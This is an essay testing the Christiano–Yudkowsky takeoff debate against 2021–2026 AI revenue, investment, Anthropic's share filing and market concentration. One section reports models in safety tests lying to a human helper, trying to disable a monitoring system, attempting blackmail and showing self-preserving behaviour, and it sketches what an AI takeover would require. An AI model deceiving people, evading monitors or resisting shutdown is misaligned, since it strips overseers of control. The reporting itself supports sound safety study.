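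Governments might also pay for AI because they fear that another country will get it first. They paid for the Manhattan Project without expecting a profit. If they did the same for AI, systems able to take over could arrive after enormous investment but before anyone had made a profit from AI.

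## What have revenue, profit and investment done since 2021?

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on research into computer hardware. He was betting on "something more like trillions" before takeoff. He expected most of it to come from investors hoping for future profit, but thought AI revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Along the way, he expected Google to spend hundreds of billions on automating AI research, chipmakers to expand so fast that they bid up the price of their supplies, and speculators to drive up the value of AI companies.

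Yudkowsky said all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment could grow quickly only if AI could make huge profits that regulators couldn't block. He also asked whether Christiano meant valuations higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's, since both had risen sharply with little effect on housing or steel.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to a bet when they discussed Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Christiano expected its revenue to climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and many programmers adopted it. He thought he might be persuaded to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's forecast.

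### How much do AI companies earn?

Until autumn 2026, nearly every figure for AI revenue was a company's own statement or a leak. On 26 October, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document that American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. On 2 November it added results up to September. Auditors have to check the annual accounts in an S-1 but not part-year accounts, and companies calculate run rates themselves. OpenAI hasn't published accounts, so its figures come mostly from people who know what it told investors.

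| Date | Run rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Anthropic: $9 billion | Press and analysts |
| Late May 2026 | Anthropic: over $47 billion | Company statement |
| July 2026 | Anthropic: $65 billion | Outside estimate |
| End of September 2026 | Anthropic: $71 billion | Company filing, unaudited |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI: about $50 billion | Leak from an investor call |
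| End of October 2026 | Anthropic: $81 billion | Company filing, unaudited |

The earliest figure comes from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, the May figure from SiliconANGLE (2026) and the July estimate from the research firm Sacra. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the two figures from Anthropic's filing, and Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* gives OpenAI's.

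OpenAI's run rate is the most doubtful number here. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company told investors its run rate was $70 billion, only a month before it reported about $50 billion. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's revenue, which was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. A run rate of $70 billion would mean $5.8 billion in September and about $2.1 billion in each of the two months before, so monthly revenue would have to dip below its second-quarter average and then nearly triple. A run rate of $50 billion would mean $4.2 billion in September and about $2.9 billion in each of the earlier months, which is fast but believable growth.

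Other leaks have been accurate. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on documents that put Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at more than $11.5 billion, and the filing later showed $11.56 billion.

The two companies have also counted revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company that keeps $20, gross accounting records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while net accounting records $80 of revenue. Futurum Group points out that Anthropic's gross method makes its sales look larger than those of companies that report net.

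Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in roughly $130 billion a year by autumn 2026, or a little over 0.1% of world output. In 2023, Christiano had guessed that general AI systems would be on track for $10 billion a year in revenue within two or three years. He was right, and if anything slightly low, since the two companies took in about $4.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of $19 billion a year. A year later their quarterly revenue was more than five times as high.

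Some forecasters have started to use revenue the way Christiano proposed. The AI Futures Project is considering revenue as one of two new measures for estimating how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that can replace programmers. It prefers the other measure, which is how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters track how quickly that gain doubles.

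### Programming tools

Christiano's forecast for coding assistants was far too low. A product that earned $10 million a year in September 2021 and doubled annually would have reached about $210 million by February 2026. By then Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had passed a run rate of $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. That single product's run rate was about twelve times the $210 million. Growing from $10 million to $2.5 billion in that time requires growth of about 3.5-fold a year.

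Revenue also grew suddenly. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public in May 2025, and in December it said the tool had reached a revenue run rate of $1 billion within six months. Yudkowsky deserves some credit, because he had named lightly regulated products like Codex as his best bet for a sudden jump.

But programmers had been paying for weaker assistants since 2022, before Claude Code came out, and Christiano had predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He also said that usefulness would rise smoothly while income moved in steps, depending on when companies chose to release products. Customer demand can also make income jump. If an assistant completes 40% of the tasks a programmer gives it, checking its work may take longer than doing the tasks by hand. Once it completes 60%, it may save hours a day, and then everyone in the office wants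 it at the same time.

Anthropic's total revenue looks much smoother. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that it grew 9.4-fold in 2024 and 11.9-fold in 2025. If the last quarter of 2026 only matches October's run rate, revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, 11.7 times that of 2025. In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky considered a bet that Christiano would win if income followed a smooth exponential curve and Yudkowsky would win if it was "jumpier". Anthropic's curve is about as smooth as Christiano could have hoped for, but it rises roughly tenfold a year, whereas he had expected Codex revenue to double.

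### Capital expenditure

Most of the money goes into data centres and chips, and the largest technology companies are doing most of the building. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up what four of them have told investors to expect for 2026:

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
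| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These are company forecasts, but by September the four had spent more than $515 billion. Their third-quarter spending of over $210 billion was 84% of what they spent in the whole of 2024. The yearly total has therefore nearly tripled in two years, growing about 70% a year. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre owners could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

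Christiano would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending had leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year, but it hasn't. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capital expenditure over their whole existence at more than $2 trillion. If yearly spending passes $1 trillion in 2027, it will have grown by about 60% that year, well below the fourfold annual growth at which investors would start to miss profitable intermediate projects.

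Capital expenditure includes computers that serve customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, so it doesn't measure research spending. Nobody publishes a clean total for AI research, but the running costs of Anthropic and OpenAI give some idea. Together they spent about $38 billion in the third quarter of 2026, some of it on serving customers. That is nearly four times what Christiano thought the whole world spent on AI research in a year.

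Spending is still short of the trillions a year that he expected before takeoff. The four companies plan to spend the equivalent of about 0.6% of world output in 2026, whereas he imagined investors putting "a significant fraction" of world output into AI research. His forecast was about the period before takeoff, so it could still come true.

Valuations have already passed the levels Yudkowsky asked about. Tesla and Bitcoin were each worth less than $1 trillion when he and Christiano spoke. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion including staff share options. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) put its value at about $2 trillion after trading began at $111.50.

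Christiano's forecast about chips was less accurate. He expected rivals to erode Nvidia's enormous markup and its shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. He accepted the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison. Four years later, Nvidia's shares were worth about eight times as much as in September 2021, and TSMC's a little over twice as much.

### Do AI companies make a profit?

Anthropic has roughly broken even in 2026, while OpenAI is losing more than it earns. These are their operating results, meaning revenue minus the cost of running the business:

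| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $41 million | −$551 million |
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | −$3.0 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion |
| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
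| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion |

Financial Express, Sacra and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) report Anthropic's results from its filing. OpenAI's results come from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and Jin describes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. These results are "adjusted" figures, which usually leave out costs such as paying staff in shares, so OpenAI's full loss may be larger. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin was 15% in the third quarter.

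Many headlines reported a much larger figure for Anthropic, a net loss of $104 billion in nine months. About $94 billion of that came from a change in the value of financing agreements, a kind of loss that grows as the company's value rises. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion in return for a note that converts into shares. If the company's value rises fivefold, the note is worth $5 billion, and the accounts show a $4 billion loss even though the company has paid out no cash.

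Anthropic has used up very little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He concludes that the company is profitable, which is too generous because its full accounts show an operating loss over the nine months.

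Anthropic has promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of computing and other infrastructure, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. Other counts are lower, depending on which contracts they include. Tully (2026), for example, in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts a "$441 billion asterisk" on the company's success. By any of these counts, Anthropic must keep growing for years to pay what it owes.

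Investors also want to know whether companies make money each time a customer uses a model, before the cost of developing the next one. Neither company has published this margin, but Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. If the $8.9 billion covers training as well as serving customers, the computing for serving cost at most 55 cents per dollar of revenue, leaving at least 45 cents for everything else. In the third quarter, total operating costs rose faster than revenue, by about 66% compared with 47%.

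Only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI must run its models for everyone else too, and it has begun to sell advertising. In August its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, which would cover about eight days of its third-quarter losses.

There is much less evidence that customers earn anything from AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026. None planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, although many expected to wait years for a payoff. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. These figures show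 demand, not customers' profits. Customers don't usually increase spending that much on a useless product, but companies can also overspend together because each fears being left behind.

### Is it a bubble?

Large companies investing in AI have begun to spend more than their businesses generate in cash. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had capital expenditure of $556.9 billion, while their operations generated $542.9 billion. They also issued $218 billion of bonds over the same period. The shortfall was the first since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. A year earlier, the companies had $143.5 billion left over.

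Suppose the four largest spenders' planned $730 billion for 2026 buys equipment that lasts six years, and investors want a 10% return. The equipment must then earn about $168 billion a year after electricity and other running costs. That is more than the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers only one year of building. The actual gap is smaller because some of the equipment isn't for AI and the cloud companies have other AI customers. Still, AI revenue probably has to grow several-fold to justify what companies have already ordered.

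Critics also point to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a customer and gets it back as $10 billion of sales, its revenue rises although no outside customer has paid anything. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic and may add $20 billion, and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. But the two companies' investments could cover at most about a third of that spending, so the rest must come from customers or other investors.

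Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them would reduce its revenue significantly. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that Google's managers admit they can't yet earn as much from advertising beside AI answers as from ordinary search links.

Professional investors had become nervous by November. In a Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more.

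However, AI companies have real sales, which are growing very fast. Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion in one quarter, whereas dot-com companies of the 1990s often had high valuations and hardly any revenue. The shortfall at the five technology giants was only $14 billion, less than 3% of the cash they generated, and they could close it quickly by building a little less. The cash they generated was a record, up 29% on the year before.

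Anthropic could also survive a bad year. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice what it owed on its computing and infrastructure commitments over the next 12 months. It then raised $107.3 billion more in November. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* rightly treats the high price as a sign of Wall Street's appetite for AI, but investors are also eager to buy during a bubble, so the price isn't evidence about future earnings.

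If investors will pay 20 times profit, Anthropic would need roughly $100 billion of profit a year to be worth $2 trillion. At a 25% profit margin, that takes $400 billion of revenue, about five times its run rate in October. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year, so it could plausibly get there. But its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and OpenAI has been cutting prices to win Anthropic's customers.

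Demand for AI is real, but nobody can yet tell whether it will be large enough to justify the investment. Like many investors in early railways, shareholders may lose a lot of money even if AI transforms the economy. A fall in share prices matters to the investment argument mainly if it stops developers from raising money.

### Money and danger side by side

AI companies were earning very little when researchers began to test their models for dangerous abilities. Here is Anthropic's revenue beside some of what developers and government testers have reported:

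| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Reports about dangerous abilities and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | March: outside testers found OpenAI's GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, though it lied to a person who was helping it past a website's security check |
| 2024 | $386 million | December: in a test, OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to switch off a system that was monitoring it |
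| 2025 | $4.6 billion | May: Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario, and Anthropic added safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make weapons |
| | | November: Anthropic disclosed that state-backed hackers had used Claude Code for most of the work in a spying campaign |
| | | December: Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the best models passed about 60% of its tests of skills needed for self-copying, up from about 5% in 2023 |
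| 2026, to September | $33.2 billion | October: Anthropic warned investors about "self-preserving behaviors" in its models and about AI research outrunning safety work |

These reports differ a lot in how worrying they are. Researchers designed the blackmail and monitoring tests to provoke misbehavior, so the results show what a model may do under pressure, not how often it does so in ordinary use. In the spying campaign, the AI worked for people who chose the targets, so the campaign is good evidence of ability but little evidence about whether an AI would act against everyone's wishes.

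Lawyers also fill a share prospectus with everything that might go wrong, partly so that investors can't complain later, but a company selling shares wants to sound safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in its filing. According to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, Anthropic's controlled tests had shown models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information, and such concerns had led its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower development.

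A takeover would require much more. An AI would have to combine these skills over a long period while people who had noticed tried to stop it, and then keep its power and computers running. None of the reports in the table describes a system that could do this, but they do describe several of the necessary skills improving at the same time, including deception, hacking and self-copying. Even if each skill improved steadily, an AI could suddenly become able to take over once the last of them was good enough, just as the first flights across the Atlantic became possible once every part of the aircraft was good enough.

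Investment in AI is also becoming harder to separate from the danger. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also warns in the filing that using AI to speed up its research may make its models advance faster than its ability to keep them safe. On the day its shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems were safe. Mowshowitz infers that the company won't slow down alone. Investors who bought the shares in November 2026 were therefore knowingly funding recursive self-improvement, which is the process Yudkowsky fears most.

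### Whose predictions have held up?

Events have supported the first half of the investment argument, since weaker AI has turned out to be valuable and investors funded it long before anyone reported an AI able to take over. The accounts show the loop that Christiano described, in which useful systems attract money for better ones. Profits have been weak. One developer has roughly broken even, and another loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Christiano's argument allowed for weak profits for a while, because he expected investors to fund AI before it became profitable.

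Yudkowsky was right about where AI would make money. Programming, which is lightly regulated, became the leading source of AI income, while world output has kept growing at its ordinary rate. Christiano thought a year of 10% world growth was very likely before any catastrophe, and Yudkowsky agreed that such a year, if AI caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. No such year has happened yet. If AI becomes dangerous without one, Yudkowsky will have been right on the point he cared about.

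Christiano would have been surprised by research worth far more than ten times what it cost, and Anthropic looks like an example. From 2023 to September 2026, its operating costs came to about $51 billion, including the cost of serving customers. At its offer price, the company was worth about 29 times that. Share prices can be wrong, and people are discussing Anthropic only because it was unusually successful. But a return that high suggests either that investors were too slow to fund this kind of AI or that they have since become too enthusiastic.

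Revenue of $100 billion a year is still weak evidence about takeoff, because it is compatible with both Yudkowsky's view and Christiano's. Yudkowsky had imagined AI companions alone becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry before the end of the world. Suppose his view gave a two-in-three chance that AI would earn this much without a catastrophe first, and Christiano's view made it certain. Someone who began at even odds should then put 60% on Christiano's view. The figure would be 75% if Yudkowsky's view instead made the catastrophe equally likely during each tenfold increase in revenue from $10 million to $10 trillion.

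Revenue in the trillions would be much better evidence, because that is what Yudkowsky called prohibited. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters of 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, which few companies of their size have ever managed, it would pass $1 trillion a year in early 2028.

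## Does heavy investment bring developers closer together or leave only a few?

Christiano was right that investors would put large sums into AI before most of it was profitable. He also expected this investment to keep any one developer from getting far ahead. Investment affects both the number of serious competitors and the gaps between them, and it can increase competition in one respect while reducing it in the other. A field of fifty developers could have one far ahead of the rest, while a field of three could be so evenly matched that the lead keeps changing.

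### What pulls developers together

The prospect of profit attracts new companies. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024. Prices, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% over the same period. The brief also tracks which developers offer the best performance available at some price. Their number grew from two to eight in about three years, and a model typically held such a position for only a few months. But a company can join this group by selling a mediocre model very cheaply, so the eight aren't necessarily all competing to build the most powerful AI.

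Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see xAI's rise as a sign that the AI market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and 17 months later its model ranked third on a popular leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers.

Some of that money pays for staff. Korinek and Vipra note that new developers often have to pay extra to hire people from the leaders. This makes entry more expensive, but it also spreads knowledge, since researchers who change jobs remember which experiments failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Ideas have also spread through publication. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. AI companies have published much less since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so fewer ideas now spread this way.

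Followers can also learn from the leaders' products. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so other developers could build on them without paying for the original training. Developers can learn a lot even from a model that is available only through a website. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), Steve Newman writes that Chinese developers appear to use American models to generate training data and to focus on areas where those models have already succeeded. He suspects that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Such copying keeps a follower close behind the leader but doesn't help it overtake.

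Diminishing returns may matter even more, because they can reduce a large lead in spending to a small lead in ability. Christiano argued that the leading projects have already made the cheap improvements, so the next ones cost more. Suppose each equal step in ability requires ten times as much total spending. A leader that has spent $100 billion would then be only 0.3 of a step ahead of a rival that has spent $50 billion.

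### Why growth in spending shortens the time lead

A rival with less money may be only slightly less capable but need years to catch up, or much less capable but need little time, depending on how fast spending is growing.

As an illustration, suppose a developer's ability depends only on how much it has spent in total. The leader's spending grows by a factor *g* every year, and a rival always spends half as much. The rival's total is therefore half the leader's, and it reaches the leader's present level when its own total has doubled. Totals also grow by a factor *g* each year, so the time lead *T*, in years, satisfies *g*^*T* = 2, which gives

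*T* = ln 2 / ln *g*

For a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget, ln 10 replaces ln 2. Here are the results for several growth rates:

| Yearly growth in spending | Time lead over a rival with half the budget | Time lead over a rival with a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 months | 17 months |
| 3.1 times | 7 months | 24 months |
| 1.7 times | 16 months | 52 months |
| 1.5 times | 20 months | 68 months |

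Two of these rates come from real data. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading AI systems grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years. Capital spending by the four big data-centre builders grew about 70% a year between 2024 and 2026, although much of the equipment they bought serves customers.

The amount of spending doesn't appear in the formula. Two developers that spend $10 million and $5 million a year are as far apart in time as two that spend $100 billion and $50 billion, if all their budgets grow at the same rate. So developers can be close during a boom because spending is growing quickly, then move apart once spending levels off, even if it stays very high.

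The gap would widen gradually. If growth suddenly fell from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, the rival with half the budget would at first be about seven months behind instead of five. Two years later it would be 15 months behind, and the gap would keep growing towards 20 months.

Fast growth in spending also helps newcomers, because old spending soon becomes a small part of the total. If spending grows fivefold a year, the leader has spent 80% of its all-time total in the last 12 months. A newcomer that matched the leader's budget for that year would have spent 80% as much as the leader overall. At 1.5-fold growth, it would have spent only a third as much. If xAI had matched the leader's spending for 17 months while spending grew 3.1-fold a year, it would also have reached about 80% of the leader's total, which makes its quick rise less surprising.

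The illustration assumes that both developers spend equally well, that money spent years ago is as useful as money spent today, and that the rival learns nothing from the leader. Copying would shorten the time lead, while better management or secret techniques at the leader would lengthen it. The formula also doesn't give the capability gap. In the example with diminishing returns, a rival with half the budget is always 0.3 of a step behind, whether that is five months of progress or 20.

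### Why a larger market may not have more firms

A market that grows tenfold often doesn't make room for many more companies, and the economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk costs and market structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a company can't get back if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. A bakery needs an oven, for example, which costs the same in a village as in a city. Other sunk costs are endogenous, meaning that companies choose how much to spend, usually on advertising or research. When the market grows, each company has more to gain from outspending its rivals, so they all raise their budgets, and the extra revenue covers that spending instead of supporting new competitors.

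In a standard textbook model, customers spend a total of *S* a year and *N* identical companies compete by choosing how much to sell. Each company earns *S*/*N*² a year after production costs but before research costs. If research costs each company a fixed amount *F*, companies enter until *S*/*N*² = *F*, so *N* = √(*S*/*F*). Quadrupling the market doubles the number of companies.

Now let each company choose the quality of its product, and suppose that raising quality by 1% adds *β*% to its research costs. In this model, 1% more quality also adds 2(*N* − 1)²/*N* per cent to a company's earnings before research. Each company improves its product until the extra earnings just cover the extra cost. If new companies keep entering until earnings only cover research, the two percentages must be equal:

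2(*N* − 1)²/*N* = *β*

The size of the market has dropped out. When *β* is 4, the equation gives *N* = 3.7, so the market supports three companies and a fourth would lose money:

| Yearly sales in the market | Companies if research costs a fixed $1 billion | Companies if they choose their research budgets | Research budget of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 | 3 | $7.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | 31 | 3 | $74 billion |

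If quality is harder to improve, so that *β* is 10, there is room for six companies. Diminishing returns therefore keep developers close in ability and leave room for more of them. *Technological concentrations*, a Times Higher Education review of Sutton's later book on technology, describes a related measure, which Sutton called alpha, of how much a company can gain from its research spending. The higher alpha is, the more concentrated an industry tends to be.

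Sutton tested his theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where advertising was the main way to outspend a rival. Román, in *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, found a similar pattern in Chile. Larger markets were less concentrated for most kinds of shop, but a few chains dominated among supermarkets, which presumably advertise more heavily, however large the market was. Neither study examined an industry like AI, but AI developers fit the theory better than supermarkets do, because customers can easily compare models and have good reason to want the best one.

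The three companies in the model are also equally good. Sutton's theory predicts that a market will have few large companies, not that one of them will get far ahead of the others.

### How this applies to AI

Korinek and Vipra use the same kind of economics to analyse AI developers. Training a model is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use is a smaller one, and answering each customer's request costs comparatively little. Large developers therefore have an advantage. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop, and serving customers costs 40 cents for every dollar of sales. A company with $30 billion in sales spends 10 cents per dollar of sales on development, which leaves a profit of 50 cents. A company with $3 billion in sales spends a full dollar per dollar of sales on development, so it loses 40 cents.

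Leading models have become more expensive so quickly that Korinek and Vipra think the number of developers a market of a given size can support is "shrinking fast". But the market is growing too, and in 2024 they couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

Both have risen greatly since then. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and Newman says a leading model now costs billions to develop. One estimate put the market for generative AI at $3 billion in 2023, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic alone had a combined revenue run rate of roughly $130 billion by autumn 2026. The market grew perhaps fortyfold while the cost of competing at the top grew more than tenfold, though these figures don't measure exactly the same things. If the cost of competing had stayed at its 2023 level, many more companies could have afforded it.

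Newman counts only five companies that have been able to spend enough, and in spring 2026 he thought Google, Meta and xAI were getting disappointing results for their money. His verdict on Google is the most debatable, because it rests partly on an informal survey of programmers who may have favoured Anthropic, and he says it would be unwise to count Google out. Even so, only a handful of the 47 companies that build language models can afford to build the best ones.

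Some of the others have already given up their independence. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important reason for these deals.

They also compare AI with earlier digital platforms, where many companies entered the market and lost money for years until only one or a few survived and made large profits. Companies entered because each hoped to outlast the others. The number of AI start-ups is therefore ambiguous evidence about whether AI will remain competitive, since investors have more to gain from funding a newcomer if they expect the winner to dominate.

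In 2024, many observers thought that AI developers' prices barely covered the cost of answering customers' requests. Prices fall that low when rivals sell nearly identical products and keep undercutting one another. Developers then have nothing left to pay for training the next model, so intense competition can eventually drive companies out of the market. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has risen well above the cost of the computing that serves its customers, at least for now.

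The comparison with platforms is limited because a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, whereas people joined Facebook because their friends were on it. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had earned about 69% of the money customers spent on generative AI in 2023, but competitors' technology still caught up.

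### Chips, electricity and shared investors

Developers can't buy more computing power than is for sale. If they double their budgets in a year but the supply of chips grows by just 20%, the price per chip rises by two-thirds, and developers can get more only by outbidding one another. According to Newman, demand is already growing faster than supply. He cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

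When computing is scarce, developers that signed contracts early have an advantage. Newman cites an estimate that OpenAI has reserved about twice as much future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. Scarcity also shifts computing towards the developers that can use it best. xAI built Colossus 1, one of the world's largest data centres, then handed it over to Anthropic because xAI couldn't make good use of it. Chinese developers also face American export controls, which limit their access to the best chips.

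Electricity has a similar effect. The OECD warns that power stations and grid connections can give companies market power, and that large companies with their own infrastructure may cope better with high energy prices than smaller rivals.

A chip shortage would also lengthen the time lead, because growth in computing matters more in the formula than growth in dollars. Newman says the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, so a rival with half the leader's computing is seven months behind. He reports a common view that this pace will become impossible by about 2030, when AI will be using most of the world's advanced chip production. If growth then fell to 25% a year, the rival would eventually be about three years behind. The lead would be only nine months if both developers also had better algorithms that doubled what each chip could do every year. When chips are scarce,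 the time lead therefore depends a lot on whether ideas still spread between developers.

The leading developers also share some backers. Korinek and Vipra list Nvidia as an investor in OpenAI, Mistral, Perplexity and Inflection, and Microsoft as an investor in OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each own part of Anthropic, which competes with Google. Such investments can help developers keep up with each other, as Anthropic might have struggled to do without Amazon's and Google's money. But they also give a few large companies influence over several developers. In 2024, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while working on competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use that position to strangle OpenAI. OpenAI evidently saw a risk in shared backers too, because in October 2024 it asked its new investors not to fund its rivals.

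### Did competition erode Nvidia's lead?

Chips are a good test of whether investment brings competitors closer together. In 2021, Christiano thought Nvidia charged a tenfold mark-up on its graphics chips (GPUs), and he expected competition to erode it now that the market was no longer small. He also thought Google had caught up very quickly with its own AI chips (TPUs), which he considered about as good as Nvidia's or slightly worse. But he admitted he had been wrong to expect Google to compete harder for Nvidia's customers.

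Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could keep such a large mark-up if investment closes gaps between companies. He also cited the leads in chipmaking held by TSMC and, before it, Intel. Christiano had said earlier in the debate that hardly anyone cared about overtaking TSMC, because the reward was tiny compared with the sums they were discussing for AI.

The rewards then became enormous, so on Christiano's view the leads of Nvidia and TSMC should both have shrunk. But Nvidia's annual accounts show that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65% in the year to January 2022 to 75% in the year to January 2025, then fell to 71% in the year to January 2026. Nvidia was therefore selling its products for about 2.9 times their direct cost at the start of that period and 3.4 times at the end. These figures cover everything Nvidia sells, so they can't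 confirm that its AI chips ever had a tenfold mark-up, but they show no sign that its lead shrank.

Nvidia also kept a huge share of the GPU market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that it had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and the OECD puts its share of the wider GPU market at 90% in 2023. Both figures leave out Google's TPUs, which aren't GPUs. By spring 2026, Google had nearly as much AI computing capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, according to Second Thoughts. Amazon and Microsoft have also been designing their own chips. Nvidia's share of all AI computing must therefore be lower than its share of GPUs. Christiano was partly right about who would compete with Nvidia, but those rivals have not forced it to cut its margins.

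Demand has been too strong. Rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip about four years old, had been falling but began to rise sharply in 2026. Customers wouldn't pay more for old chips if they could easily get enough new ones from Nvidia or anyone else.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in AI's supply chain, warns against inferring market power from concentration alone, since a company may have a large market share because its product is better. Nvidia's chips may well be better, but that explains its lead without addressing Christiano's claim that rivals with enough money would catch up.

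TSMC also stayed ahead, and most of the world's factories for advanced chips are in Taiwan. The company raised its capital expenditure by 37% to $41 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about spending so much and had spent months checking that his customers' demand was real. A rival without TSMC's customers has even more reason to be cautious.

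Yudkowsky's objection has held up better than Christiano's forecast, although Yudkowsky declined to make a forecast himself. But years of heavy investment can end even a long lead, as when Intel lost its manufacturing advantage to TSMC.

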